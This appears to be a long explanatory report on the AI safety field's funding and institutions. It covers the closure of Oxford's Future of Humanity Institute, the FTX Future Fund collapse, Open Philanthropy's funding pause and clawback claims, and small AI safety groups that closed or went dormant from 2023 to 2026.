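Oxford has explained very little. It told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Its statement to the student newspaper Cherwell, in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, thanked the researchers but gave no reason. Bostrom reported a more specific explanation, that the university lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him. Chris Timpson, who became faculty chair in 2018, declined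 to comment. Nearly all the other accounts come from people who worked at FHI or knew it well, so the faculty's side of the quarrel is largely missing.

Most of FHI's former staff blame the bureaucracy. Sandberg described a "gradual suffocation", and Flynn wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". The former employees interviewed for Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) all believed that the faculty had designed the freeze and other measures to stifle their work. Several thought that relations had worsened after Timpson arrived.

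There is strong evidence of friction, but not of malice. By then FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers weren't philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". Such an institute could easily have overwhelmed a small faculty office, and somebody at the university presumably had to deal with many of those 308 emails too. But within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI. The faculty evidently had room for some work of this kind, though a new lab may need much less administration than FHI did.

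FHI's own conduct also contributed, as several people who cared about the institute have said. Sandberg admitted that it had not invested enough in university politics and had made "serious missteps" in its communications with other parts of Oxford. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty for four years as an FHI administrator, thought Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship was probably the biggest cause of the closure. He had left long before the freeze, so he was partly guessing about later events. But he recalled partly repairing relations with the faculty while he was there, which suggests the conflict was avoidable at that stage.

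Many of the offences were trivial. The faculty reproved FHI staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. The faculty also kept paying monthly charges on a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel. Other missteps were more serious. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that the request was badly received. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021 and wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom delegated poorly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. He had sent the letter to colleagues and some allies, but somebody passed it to the faculty. Bostrom thought it was well-meant and estimated that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

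A commenter in the LessWrong thread *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024* had heard that FHI's trouble came largely from hiring many junior people quickly, which the university disliked. Another commenter called this misleading, or at most a small part of the story. The first claim is second-hand gossip, but it resembles Sandberg's view that FHI "grew too big for its hole".

The best-known controversy came too late to explain the hiring freeze, which was already more than two years old. In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, with an apology, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. The email claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and contained a racial slur. The university suspended Bostrom, investigated, and concluded in August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. A person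 Oxford had consulted before the controversy, in a review of FHI's position, wrote in the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday* that relations were "already highly dysfunctional".

The email could still have influenced the late 2023 decision. When Bostrom asked, the university told him the email had played no part, but it had just cleared him and had little reason to say otherwise. The suspension also did practical damage, because Bostrom could not contact his colleagues and the university refused to discuss FHI's future with anyone but him, as its director.

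Wider worries about reputation are the explanation with the least evidence. FHI was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The movement's richest backer, Sam Bankman-Fried, was disgraced when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022. By then, FHI shared an office building with effective altruist charities. One commenter in the thread sympathized with Oxford because some of FHI's work had become activism, citing a proposal for a national biosecurity institute. Another replied that social scientists publish policy proposals all the time. Nobody at Oxford has publicly given reputation as a reason, and the FTX scandal came after the freeze began.

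The quarrel over administration, to which both sides contributed, is therefore the best explanation for the freeze. The later scandals may have driven away allies, but FHI was already shrinking because the faculty had stopped it from replacing its staff.

People often compare FHI with the Global Priorities Institute, founded in 2018 in the same faculty to study how to do the most good. Ough noted that it had survived the faculty's bureaucracy and that its work looked more like conventional academic research. But it also closed, at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI, without giving a reason on its website. A more conventional institute could evidently get along with the faculty for longer.

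### What left, and when

Some of FHI's best-known alumni had left well before the freeze. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their output. Ó hÉigeartaigh became the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. FHI expected and even encouraged such departures, since it liked to start new subjects and hand them on once they were established.

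The AI governance team is harder to classify, because it left FHI but is still part of the field and gained more freedom to hire. Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to study how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, and his group became FHI's largest team. It left Oxford in 2021, after the freeze had begun, and became an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg wrote that the team left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the faculty. Given FHI's habits, the team might have become independent eventually anyway, but the restrictions seem to have determined when it left.

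FHI's research scholars programme, which began in 2018, gave promising young researchers two years to explore the institute's subjects and find their own, so the scholars would have left even without a freeze. The freeze prevented later cohorts from joining, a loss that counts of departures don't include. Sandberg especially regretted losing the junior researchers, many of whom have since done well elsewhere.

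Most of the senior researchers have stayed in the field. Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, another part of the university. By 2025, he and Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, were at Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit with no ties to the university. Sandberg joined the Mimir Centre in Stockholm, which he hopes will become something like FHI for northern Europe. Drexler still works on AI governance. After the closure, Bostrom's website listed him as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

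In its last years, FHI started a programme on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences and what people would owe them if they did. Patrick Butlin, the lead author of FHI's 2023 paper on consciousness in AI, also worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which published a good deal on the subject. That institute closed within 15 months of FHI, but other researchers continue this work.

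FHI's mix of subjects has no obvious successor. Its philosophers, computer scientists and biosecurity researchers worked on the same corridor and argued at shared whiteboards. They had no teaching duties and little pressure to publish in journals. Someone proposed an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, but one former member told Sandberg that copying the structure would achieve little without the right people and intellectual culture.

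Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, would probably consider the loss smaller. She told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risks. Moorhouse listed more than a dozen ideas that FHI had originated or developed. One was the "unilateralist's curse", the idea that if many people can each take a risky action alone, the most optimistic of them is likely to go ahead even when most think it unwise.

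### The bargain with a university

Oxford helped FHI considerably at the start. Bostrom secured Martin's money through the university's fundraising office, and the Oxford name must have helped a small group with unusual interests get heard by ministers and the United Nations. FHI could also fund doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. Sandberg compared the university to a coral reef, full of nooks where odd fish could live.

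University rules constrained FHI more as it grew. It had to use university pay scales, and Sandberg found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. In 2020 the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world before a second wave. A donor offered the money, but accepting it would have been too difficult for the university, partly because Kulveit planned to hire outside software engineers. The expansion never happened, and ordinary university procedures would probably have prevented it even without a hiring freeze.

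The short contracts got around the university's reluctance to dismiss people, but they also meant the faculty could easily shrink the institute by no longer approving replacements. The philosopher Richard Chappell commented on Pablo's post that such contracts put off mid-career academics, especially those with families, who won't give up a permanent job for a temporary one.

At a 2019 brainstorming session on what might destroy the institute, many FHI staff suggested some form of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. They later discussed joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics faculty, leaving the university, or hiring a chief executive to run FHI while Bostrom directed the research. They suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the move to physics, though Ough reports no proof of this. Leaving the university didn't depend on another part of Oxford accepting them,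 and GovAI had shown that it could work, but many were reluctant to give up the Oxford affiliation. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when FHI was still near its full size.

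## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund and the freezes that followed, from November 2022

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, leaving many AI safety researchers without money that its Future Fund had promised them. FHI, by contrast, had grant money that its university would not let it spend.

The donor was the Future Fund, a grantmaking arm of the foundation attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, who had gone into finance to earn money to give away. His colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made large contributions. The fund supported work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety, protection against pandemics and the growth of the effective altruism movement.

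### How the fund grew

The FTX Future Fund (2022) launched in late February 2022 with a team of four. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could distribute up to $1 billion. According to its first progress report (FTX Future Fund, 2022), it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by mid-June.

The small team could move this quickly because it let other people choose many of the grants. It gave more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to give away on its behalf. The staff checked each proposal mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours. The fund also accepted 4% of the 1,700 applications it received through an open call. The staff chose only 25 grants and investments themselves, but these were worth $73 million, more than half the total.

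The fund had set aside over $100 million for the regrantors, who had used about $31 million of it by June. More than half of them had not yet made a grant. The rest of the budget was only an authorization to spend, and it depended on FTX continuing to make money. The American Bankruptcy Institute noted that the fund had not disclosed its endowment.

Of the fund's 262 grants, the 41 largest totaled $109 million, while the 119 grants under $50,000 totaled $2 million. The fund's collapse therefore affected a few organizations expecting large sums and many individuals expecting small ones. More than 20 university students, for example, had received between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer projects, mostly in AI safety.

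### What the $530 million was

The best-known figure for FTX's role in AI comes from *The New York Times*, which reported that FTX had given or promised over $530 million to more than 70 AI-related organizations. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022) repeated the figure and gave its largest component, $500 million for Anthropic. This was an investment in exchange for shares. It was part of a $580 million funding round led by Bankman-Fried, according to *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022). When FTX went bankrupt, its creditors had a claim on the shares, but Anthropic kept the cash.

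Without Anthropic, the total falls to about $30 million, which is less than 6% of the headline figure and matches the amount the *Times* reported for the Future Fund's AI safety grants. The other published totals differ mainly because they cover different dates or causes.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Mid-June 2022 | 76 grants and investments in AI |
| $132 million | Mid-June 2022 | All 262 grants and investments, for every cause |
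| $160 million | September 2022 | Everything given or pledged, for every cause |
| $30 million | Late 2022 | Grants for AI safety |
| $530 million | Late 2022 | The $30 million for AI safety and the $500 million investment in Anthropic |

In June the fund expected to make another $25 million of grants soon, which would have brought its total to $157 million. This explains nearly all of the increase to $160 million. The AI total also grew over the summer, to about $32 million by August, according to a count from the fund's grants database.

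These figures include money promised as well as money paid, and AI safety is loosely defined. For example, one of the larger AI grants was $5 million to Ought for Elicit, a research assistant built on language models, which the fund hoped would also help people supervise more capable AI systems. But the AI total may leave out some relevant money, such as part of the $15 million that Longview Philanthropy received to make its own grants. The "70 organizations" probably include individuals too, since many of the fund's AI grants went to single researchers and students.

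Even $30 million was a lot for AI safety at the time. The fund had committed it in roughly six months, a rate of about $60 million a year. By comparison, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023. If the Future Fund had kept up its pace, it would probably have become the largest donor in the field.

### The collapse

In early November the news site CoinDesk raised doubts about FTX's ties to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and found that FTX no longer had much of the money. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on November 10. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

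Grantees who had been promised money but not paid now had nothing to spend. Those who had been paid worried about clawback. Under US bankruptcy law, an estate can demand the return of money that an insolvent company gave away in the two years before it failed, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The Future Fund was less than nine months old, so all its grants fell within that period, but the estate would still have to show that FTX was already insolvent when it paid.

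The possibility of a claim by the FTX estate was enough to make a careful recipient stop spending. If a nonprofit with $3 million in the bank and costs of $2 million a year set aside $1 million that had come from FTX, its runway would fall from 18 months to 12, even if the estate never asked for the money back. A nonprofit that had already spent its FTX grant was in a worse position, because any repayment would have to come from other donors' money.

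Some grantees also thought they should return the money even if the law didn't require it, because it might have belonged to FTX's customers. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano started after leaving OpenAI, had received $1.25 million. In a statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, it said the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to customers or creditors, and that it would set the sum aside until it could return it responsibly. It called the decision easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were willing to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy lists a $1.25 million grant to the center that same month, which appears to have replaced the full amount.

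Few other grantees had such willing supporters, and the donors who might have helped were getting poorer too. In mid-2022 *Forbes* estimated Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion, about half of all the money that seemed to be available for effective altruist causes. That fortune was gone, and technology shares, which made up part of Dustin Moskovitz's wealth, had fallen over the previous year.

### Open Philanthropy's pause

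Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX, but it expected requests from many of the Future Fund's grantees. Within days, it announced that it was "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments". Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is an important moral priority. The pause covered three longtermist programmes: AI risk, biosecurity, and the growth of the effective altruism community. It did not affect Open Philanthropy's work on global health.

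Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the announcement, expected the pause to last a month or so. Open Philanthropy would honour its existing commitments and provide whatever its main grantees needed to avoid serious disruption. It would still make some urgent grants, especially small ones, if they seemed very likely to meet its future standard. People could still apply for funding, but Open Philanthropy would not evaluate most new applications until the pause ended.

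On November 16 Open Philanthropy invited applications from people and groups affected by the collapse, including those the Future Fund had never paid, those who wanted to set Future Fund money aside for creditors, and those hurt in some other way. It would hold them to the same standard as other applicants, while taking the value of stability into account, and it warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It aimed to answer non-urgent applicants within six weeks, or later if it was unsure where the new standard should be.

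One reader suggested that Open Philanthropy insure grantees against clawback, which might cost little and would spare many people worry. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the organization did not expect to do so. Another commenter noted that insurance can make claims more likely. For example, someone with a broken leg has little reason to sue a philosophy student who has no money, but would probably reconsider if the student were insured.

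It is unclear how much Open Philanthropy gave through this call. The only total it published is $753,162 for helping individual grantees change careers, and some of those changes may have taken people out of the field. The total excludes grants to organizations, which are listed elsewhere in its database.

### A higher bar

Open Philanthropy's pause lasted about seven weeks and ended around the turn of the year. The public explanation, *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023), did not appear until January 30.

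During the pause, staff had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made over the previous 18 months, along with some made by the Future Fund and other FTX donors. They sorted the grants into tiers by how much good each seemed to do for its cost. Open Philanthropy would now fund grants that met the standard of the top four tiers, and fifth-tier grants only under certain conditions, such as when they took little time to investigate. By dollar value, about 40% of its own past grantmaking would have reached the top four tiers, and about 70% the top five. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable estimate of how much would have qualified.

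Open Philanthropy expected its longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, not fall by 45%, because it now had many more good applicants to choose from. Money that would once have gone to its weaker grantees would go to stronger projects that had lost their FTX funding. An organization could therefore lose its Open Philanthropy grant because of FTX's collapse even if FTX had never funded it. When a reader asked whether to expect a wave of such losses, Karnofsky replied that there would be more than usual, but that Open Philanthropy tried to give grantees time to plan.

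Open Philanthropy could have set a lower bar. It calculated how much it could spend each year for its capital to last between 20 and 50 years. With a real return of 5% a year, spending 8% of the original capital annually would exhaust it in about 20 years, and 5.5% in about 50. The new policy left room for spending to roughly double before reaching the 20-year rate, so Open Philanthropy was starting at around 4%, a rate at which the capital would grow. Karnofsky held back because he expected good opportunities to increase faster than the money over the next few years. He described the exercise as messy and pragmatic.

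Several readers had argued about this in the comments on the November announcement. One wanted Open Philanthropy to increase its longtermist spending significantly for a year or so to make up for some of the loss. Another replied that a Future Fund grant didn't prove a project was worth supporting, and that keeping weak projects alive for a year or more would be a poor use of money during a downturn. This commenter preferred three-month grants to help people move on. A third suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about. This commenter thought an extra dollar should now achieve an unusual amount, because the researchers and their ideas were still there.

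The third argument is most persuasive for the first few months. Somebody had already found and vetted these people, and many would take other jobs if nobody paid them soon. The argument weakens with time, because the Future Fund had deliberately made quick decisions, expecting some of its bets to fail. Open Philanthropy partly acted on the argument by including some FTX grants in its ranking.

Open Philanthropy did not publish the ranking. Leaders of several groups, including Lightcone Infrastructure and Rethink Priorities, said they would be happy for it to reveal where they ranked. A commenter who had worked at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, said that not knowing what Open Philanthropy would fund made its team more hesitant to launch organizations in these areas. This kind of stalled growth is almost impossible to measure, because organizations that were never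 founded don't show up in counts of hiring freezes.

### Which groups froze?

Open Philanthropy's freeze on grants is well documented, but there is much less evidence of hiring freezes at particular AI safety organizations, and most of the prominent cases cannot be confirmed.

On November 23, Rethink Priorities, a research group that works on AI as well as animal welfare and global health, published *Rethink Priorities’ Leadership Statement on the FTX situation*, in which Wildeford, Davis and colleagues condemned any misuse of customers' money. A reader welcomed the news that current staff faced no layoffs or pay cuts and asked whether the group would freeze hiring for certain positions. The absence of layoffs does not show whether it did.

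The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, had more at stake because it had received $6.5 million from FTX, according to Nover's *Hard Numbers* (2023). But Open Philanthropy gave it $4 million in general support in April 2023, and it was evidently still able to take on new projects. A month later it published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the heads of the leading AI companies signed. There is no clear evidence of a freeze at Redwood Research either, and its supporters included both Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). MIRI had been funding itself with cryptocurrency donations from 2021 and did not need the Future Fund's money.

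Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, did contract. It had received about $4 million from FTX, which it spent mostly on the forum and on a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI safety and related causes. It closed the office in March 2023. The timing suggests a connection, but Lightcone's leaders also gave other reasons, above all their doubts about whether the community that used the office was doing good. The FTX scandal had contributed to those doubts, so the collapse may have mattered here as much by changing the leaders' minds as by reducing their budget.

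The losses are clearest for individuals. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that the fund had awarded more than $100,000 each to at least 20 researchers at leading universities, and more than $13 million in total to university projects. These sums cover all the fund's causes. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* reports that Korbinian Kettnaker, a Cambridge doctoral student, gave up his PhD after the money fell through. A nonprofit can postpone hiring and keep its current staff, but a student who loses their only grant has to find another income.

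The obvious alternative for such people was the Long-Term Future Fund, whose typical grant for AI safety was about $25,000, but it was soon short of money too. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) reports that in September 2023 one of the fund's managers estimated that it needed another $450,000 a month for the next six months. That would have paid for about 18 typical grants a month. Part of the gap was unrelated to FTX, because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding the fund directly and would only match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million.

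Shorter grants would have spread the money further, but one grantmaker objected that independent researchers already found it hard to live on 12-month grants. With three-month grants, many would spend much of their time looking for jobs and some would leave for universities or companies, so a funder could support the same number of people and still get less research.

### Clawback in practice

The largest settlement by a group close to AI safety came from the American branch of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organizations. In late 2023 it asked a court to approve a $22.5 million payment to the FTX estate, the same amount it had received from FTX in 2022. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, guessed in *Habryka's Quick takes* that Open Philanthropy was paying. Someone replying on behalf of Effective Ventures said only that the charity had already secured the money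 and that none of its projects would have to contribute.

The settlement therefore cost those projects nothing further. Its effect on the field depends on where the money came from. If Habryka was right, $22.5 million that could have paid for future work went to FTX's creditors, and applicants unknowingly lost funding to the settlement.

Lightcone failed to reach an early agreement with the FTX estate. It offered about $700,000, which was most of its assets and cash and more than it had left of the FTX grants when the exchange collapsed. Lightcone says the estate refused without making a counteroffer. In 2024, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, the estate demanded $5 million, which it said had helped to buy a former hotel in Berkeley where Lightcone holds conferences.

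Lightcone denied that it had $5 million of FTX's money. A comment Habryka posted in November 2022, long before the claim, supports Lightcone's account of the hotel. Writing under the statement by Beckstead and colleagues, he said that Lightcone had chosen a different funder for a loan to buy property because he already distrusted Bankman-Fried and didn't want a long relationship with him. He had been willing to accept grants because they left more of other donors' money for better uses and because he expected FTX to interfere less with Lightcone's work. But court documents list six payments from FTX to Lightcone's parent charity between March and October 2022, so the estate had a claim of some kind even if it was wrong about the hotel.

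Habryka's caution about the loan limited the damage, but Lightcone still faced a claim for grants it had already spent, even though it had avoided a long relationship with the funder. He also wrote that almost everyone he asked had warned him that Bankman-Fried lied more than most people, though none of them expected fraud on this scale. Such warnings seldom reached the grantees, partly because the people who gave them feared retaliation and asked him to keep them confidential.

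The estate also explored recovering the $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety. Such sums were far smaller than what it made from selling its shares in Anthropic. In March 2024 it agreed to sell about two thirds of the shares for $884 million, and by June it had sold the rest for about $452 million. The total of $1.34 billion was nearly 2.7 times what FTX had paid, and the profit was about 28 times the total of the Future Fund's grants for AI safety.

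In October 2024 a court approved a plan to pay nearly all of FTX's creditors more than the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the bankruptcy. Many customers still felt cheated, because the cryptocurrencies they had deposited had since risen sharply in price. This outcome weakens the moral case for returning grants, though nobody could responsibly have planned on it in November 2022. The Alignment Research Center had foreseen the possibility and reserved the right to change its decision to return its grant if customers and creditors unexpectedly got their money back.

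### How much did the collapse explain?

By the summer of 2023, people in the field were complaining that money was short. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote in July that grantmakers had for years had more money than good projects, but that within the past month or two the reverse had become true. Lightspeed Grants, a programme backed by SFF, received about 600 applications and had far too little money to fund all the promising ones.

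A six-month delay is consistent with the collapse as a cause, since someone who received a year's funding in mid-2022 would have run out in mid-2023. But the field was also growing quickly. *Observations on the funding landscape* cites rough estimates of 20 full-time technical AI safety researchers at the end of 2016 and 300 in September 2022. Public interest then surged following the release of ChatGPT, which came less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy. Even a donor with an unchanged budget would have had to turn more people away.

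The size of the loss also depends on whether one compares 2023 with 2022 or with what people had expected. Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund together spent roughly $80 million on AI safety in 2023. If the Future Fund had continued at $60 million a year and the others had spent the same amount, the total would have been $140 million. By this measure, the collapse removed about 43% of the money the field might have had. The decline from 2022 was smaller. Stephen McAleese estimated in July 2023 that the main effective altruist donors would spend about 30% less on AI safety than in 2022, and *Observations on the funding landscape* suggested that even this was too pessimistic about Open Philanthropy.

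Other donors partly filled the gap. SFF expected to give between $30 million and $42 million in 2023, up from about $18 million the year before, although not all of it was for AI. Five new grantmaking programmes appeared that year, four of which planned to give a total of between $8.5 million and $9.7 million, some of it from existing donors such as Jaan Tallinn. Manifund's programme used the same regranting method as the Future Fund, on a much smaller scale.

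Falling technology shares probably mattered less. Open Philanthropy said it would have had to raise its bar for grants somewhat even without FTX, because its capital had shrunk and its spending was growing. It also said Meta shares were a smaller part of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth than people assumed. Meta's share price then nearly tripled in 2023, so if falling shares had been the main problem, it should have eased just as researchers began to complain.

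Open Philanthropy also had too few people to assess applications. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, and she said all its AI teams were understaffed. The Future Fund's closure had worsened this shortage, since the field lost both a team that could approve a grant in 72 hours and the regrantors who found many of its grantees. Some good applicants in 2023 went without money because nobody had time to read their proposals.

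Kahn had also feared that the scandal would put talented students off the field. The large number of applications in 2023 suggests that this did not happen on a scale that mattered, though some applicants were presumably people left without funding by the Future Fund's collapse.

The collapse explains less and less of any slow growth after 2023. Over two years, Open Philanthropy more than doubled its staff to about 110 and nearly doubled its annual giving to more than $750 million across all its causes. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) shows total effective altruist grantmaking falling after 2022, but a commenter attributed the whole decline to global health and thought other causes had been stable or growing. By 2025, Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, was giving nearly 14 times as much to AI safety in a year as the Future Fund had committed to it in total.

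The collapse left the field more dependent on a single donor. In June 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would stop supporting a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and by default would not enter new ones in the near term. This had no direct connection with FTX, but groups that lost their grants no longer had an alternative comparable to the Future Fund, where they could have applied in early 2022.

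## Small organizations that closed or went dormant, 2023 to 2026

After the Future Fund collapsed, small AI safety groups had fewer places to apply for money, and several closed or stopped most of their work over the next few years. Some had reasons other than a lack of money. One group stopped when its founder took another job, and one grantmaking fund closed with $3.7 million still to give away.

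| Organization | What it did | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support | Helped newcomers enter the field | Paused indefinitely in 2023 | A funding decision that came too late, and an exhausted leader |
| Center for AI Policy | Lobbied the US Congress | Laid off most of its staff in 2025 | Funders refused |
| Arkose | Introduced machine-learning professionals to AI safety | Closed in 2025 | Funders refused |
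| Meridian Institute | Administered the AI Safety Fund, among much other work | Wound down in 2025 | Its own finances, largely unrelated to AI |
| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | Built software for estimates and forecasts | Reduced to maintenance in 2026 | Its founder left for Google DeepMind |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Made small grants, mostly for AI safety | Closed in 2026 | Its managers stepped back, and a new fund replaced it |
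| Emerging Challenges Fund | Pooled donations from the public | Closed to new donations in 2026 | Its parent chose to concentrate on large donors |

None of these seven closures clearly happened because a single large funder changed its mind, though some people suspected this in the case of the Center for AI Policy.

### Waiting for an answer

AI Safety Support helped people who wanted to work on AI safety but knew nobody in the field. It talked to newcomers, published a newsletter, offered free health coaching, ran a Slack workspace for alignment researchers and acted as fiscal sponsor for other projects. JJ Hepburn, who ran it, announced that the organization was pausing indefinitely.

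Hepburn said the pause was caused by both burnout and lack of money. The organization had run out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to decide on its application. By then Hepburn was no longer looking for funding, because even a full grant would eventually run out and Hepburn did not want to be in charge when it did. One commenter who knew the organization attributed the pause entirely to lack of money. The two causes are hard to separate, since not knowing for months whether you will be paid is exhausting.

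A few days after the announcement, Hepburn found out that the LTFF had delayed its decision because it was also short of money. Hepburn reasoned that the fund would already have rejected an application below its usual standard, so the long wait, which had looked like a bad sign, had probably been a good one. A few weeks earlier, a donor who could have funded the whole organization for a year had held back, assuming that the LTFF had plenty of money and must know of some problem. Hepburn could have corrected the donor's assumption if the fund had explained the delay. The story about the donor comes only from Hepburn, but the LTFF's shortage in 2023 is well documented.

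Some of AI Safety Support's work continued. The Australian charity behind it kept supporting other projects, Hepburn started a new organization called Ashgro, and a volunteer group, AI Safety Quest, took over some of the advice to newcomers. One researcher had hoped AI Safety Support would eventually sponsor work visas in Britain and said the pause might affect their decision to move there. Someone replied that they still planned to set up a research organization in the country.

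AI Safety Camp also came close to closing. The camp puts newcomers into small research teams, which mostly work online and alongside a job or degree. Its organizers, Linda Linsefors and a colleague who writes as Remmelt, wrote in *Funding case AI Safety Camp* that they had frozen a year's salary for three staff. One left, and the other two ran the next edition, with about 150 participants, as volunteers. The organizers had also set aside $255,000 of FTX money in case of a clawback. That would have paid for four editions on the camp's minimum budget of $58,000, or about 80% of one at the normal $313,000.

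An evaluator who had assessed AI Safety Camp for both the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave the organizers a partial explanation. He was too busy to assess it again, but guessed that he would not be very interested in most of its current projects. The organizers thought they had spent too little time explaining their views to funders. They raised enough for a minimum-budget edition, and *We don't want to post again* (Remmelt, 2025) soon appealed for funds for the next one. By its twelfth edition, the camp had an offer from SFF to match donations until March 2026.

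In 2025 Apart Research, which runs weekend research hackathons and trains the most promising participants, asked the public for $954,800 to keep eight staff for a year. In the forum thread *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, one of its leaders explained that Apart had been confident of a grant from the LTFF and had not realized that the fund was short of money again. According to Apart, its application was the second-highest rated of those its evaluator handled, and the LTFF rejected it only because of the size of the request. Apart had also planned its growth assuming that its funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024. Apart survived, and by late 2025 it reported that it was operating at capacity and had more qualified applicants than it could support.

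### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in June 2023 with four volunteers. According to its launch announcement, its first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. CAIP wanted Congress to require private audits for developers of the most advanced AI systems, and to create a small government office that could block a system's release if the audit seemed inadequate. It also proposed rules on legal liability and on tracking large purchases of AI chips. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that may lobby freely, so donations to it were not tax-deductible.

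CAIP reached its full size of ten staff in January 2025. Four months later its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that it would have to close within 30 days. It was spending $133,000 a month and had about $150,000 left. In less than two years it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and persuaded three of them to strengthen draft bills, though none of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe saw no sensible way to shrink because two lobbyists already had to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

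CAIP did not receive the funding it sought. According to its *Donate* page, it ended most of its active work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff.

Green-Lowe had asked Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the LTFF, MIRI and several others for money without success. Some replied that they had better opportunities, some that they no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some that third parties had told them CAIP was not worth funding. None gave him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. One donor did describe evaluating groups by estimating how much good their bills would do if passed and how close the bills had come to passing.

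Green-Lowe could not see why that method counted against CAIP, whose bills were less likely to pass than most but would do much more good if they did. But the result depends on a very small probability. A bill worth 100 units of benefit with a 1% chance of passing has the same expected value as one worth 2 units with a 50% chance. If the first bill's chance is really 0.1%, its expected value is a tenth as large, and nobody can reliably tell whether a bill has a 1% or a 0.1% chance of passing Congress. Two careful funders could therefore reach opposite conclusions about CAIP.

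CAIP had also changed leaders since donors first supported it. Thomas Larsen, its co-founder and first chief executive, left in the spring of 2024. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than expected, doubted that CAIP could achieve enough before superintelligence arrived, and preferred research and writing. Green-Lowe came to believe that funders had inferred far too much from his departure.

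*The Center for AI Policy has shut down*, written by a former employee, blames both CAIP and its funders. It says CAIP hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise, and that its staff disagreed about strategy. The former employee gave these mistakes more weight after talking to people who knew the funders, but also thought funders set too high a bar for advocacy and estimated that advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety money. That estimate is rough, with a stated range of 1% to 15%, because many funders don't publish grants of this kind.

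CAIP's hasty hiring was probably connected to how easily it raised money in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took him 80 hours to find and recruit each new employee and one hour to raise the money for a year of that person's salary, so he had every reason to hire as fast as he could. Donors who decided in half an hour cannot have known much about CAIP, so its popularity in 2024 is no better a guide to its quality than its unpopularity in 2025.

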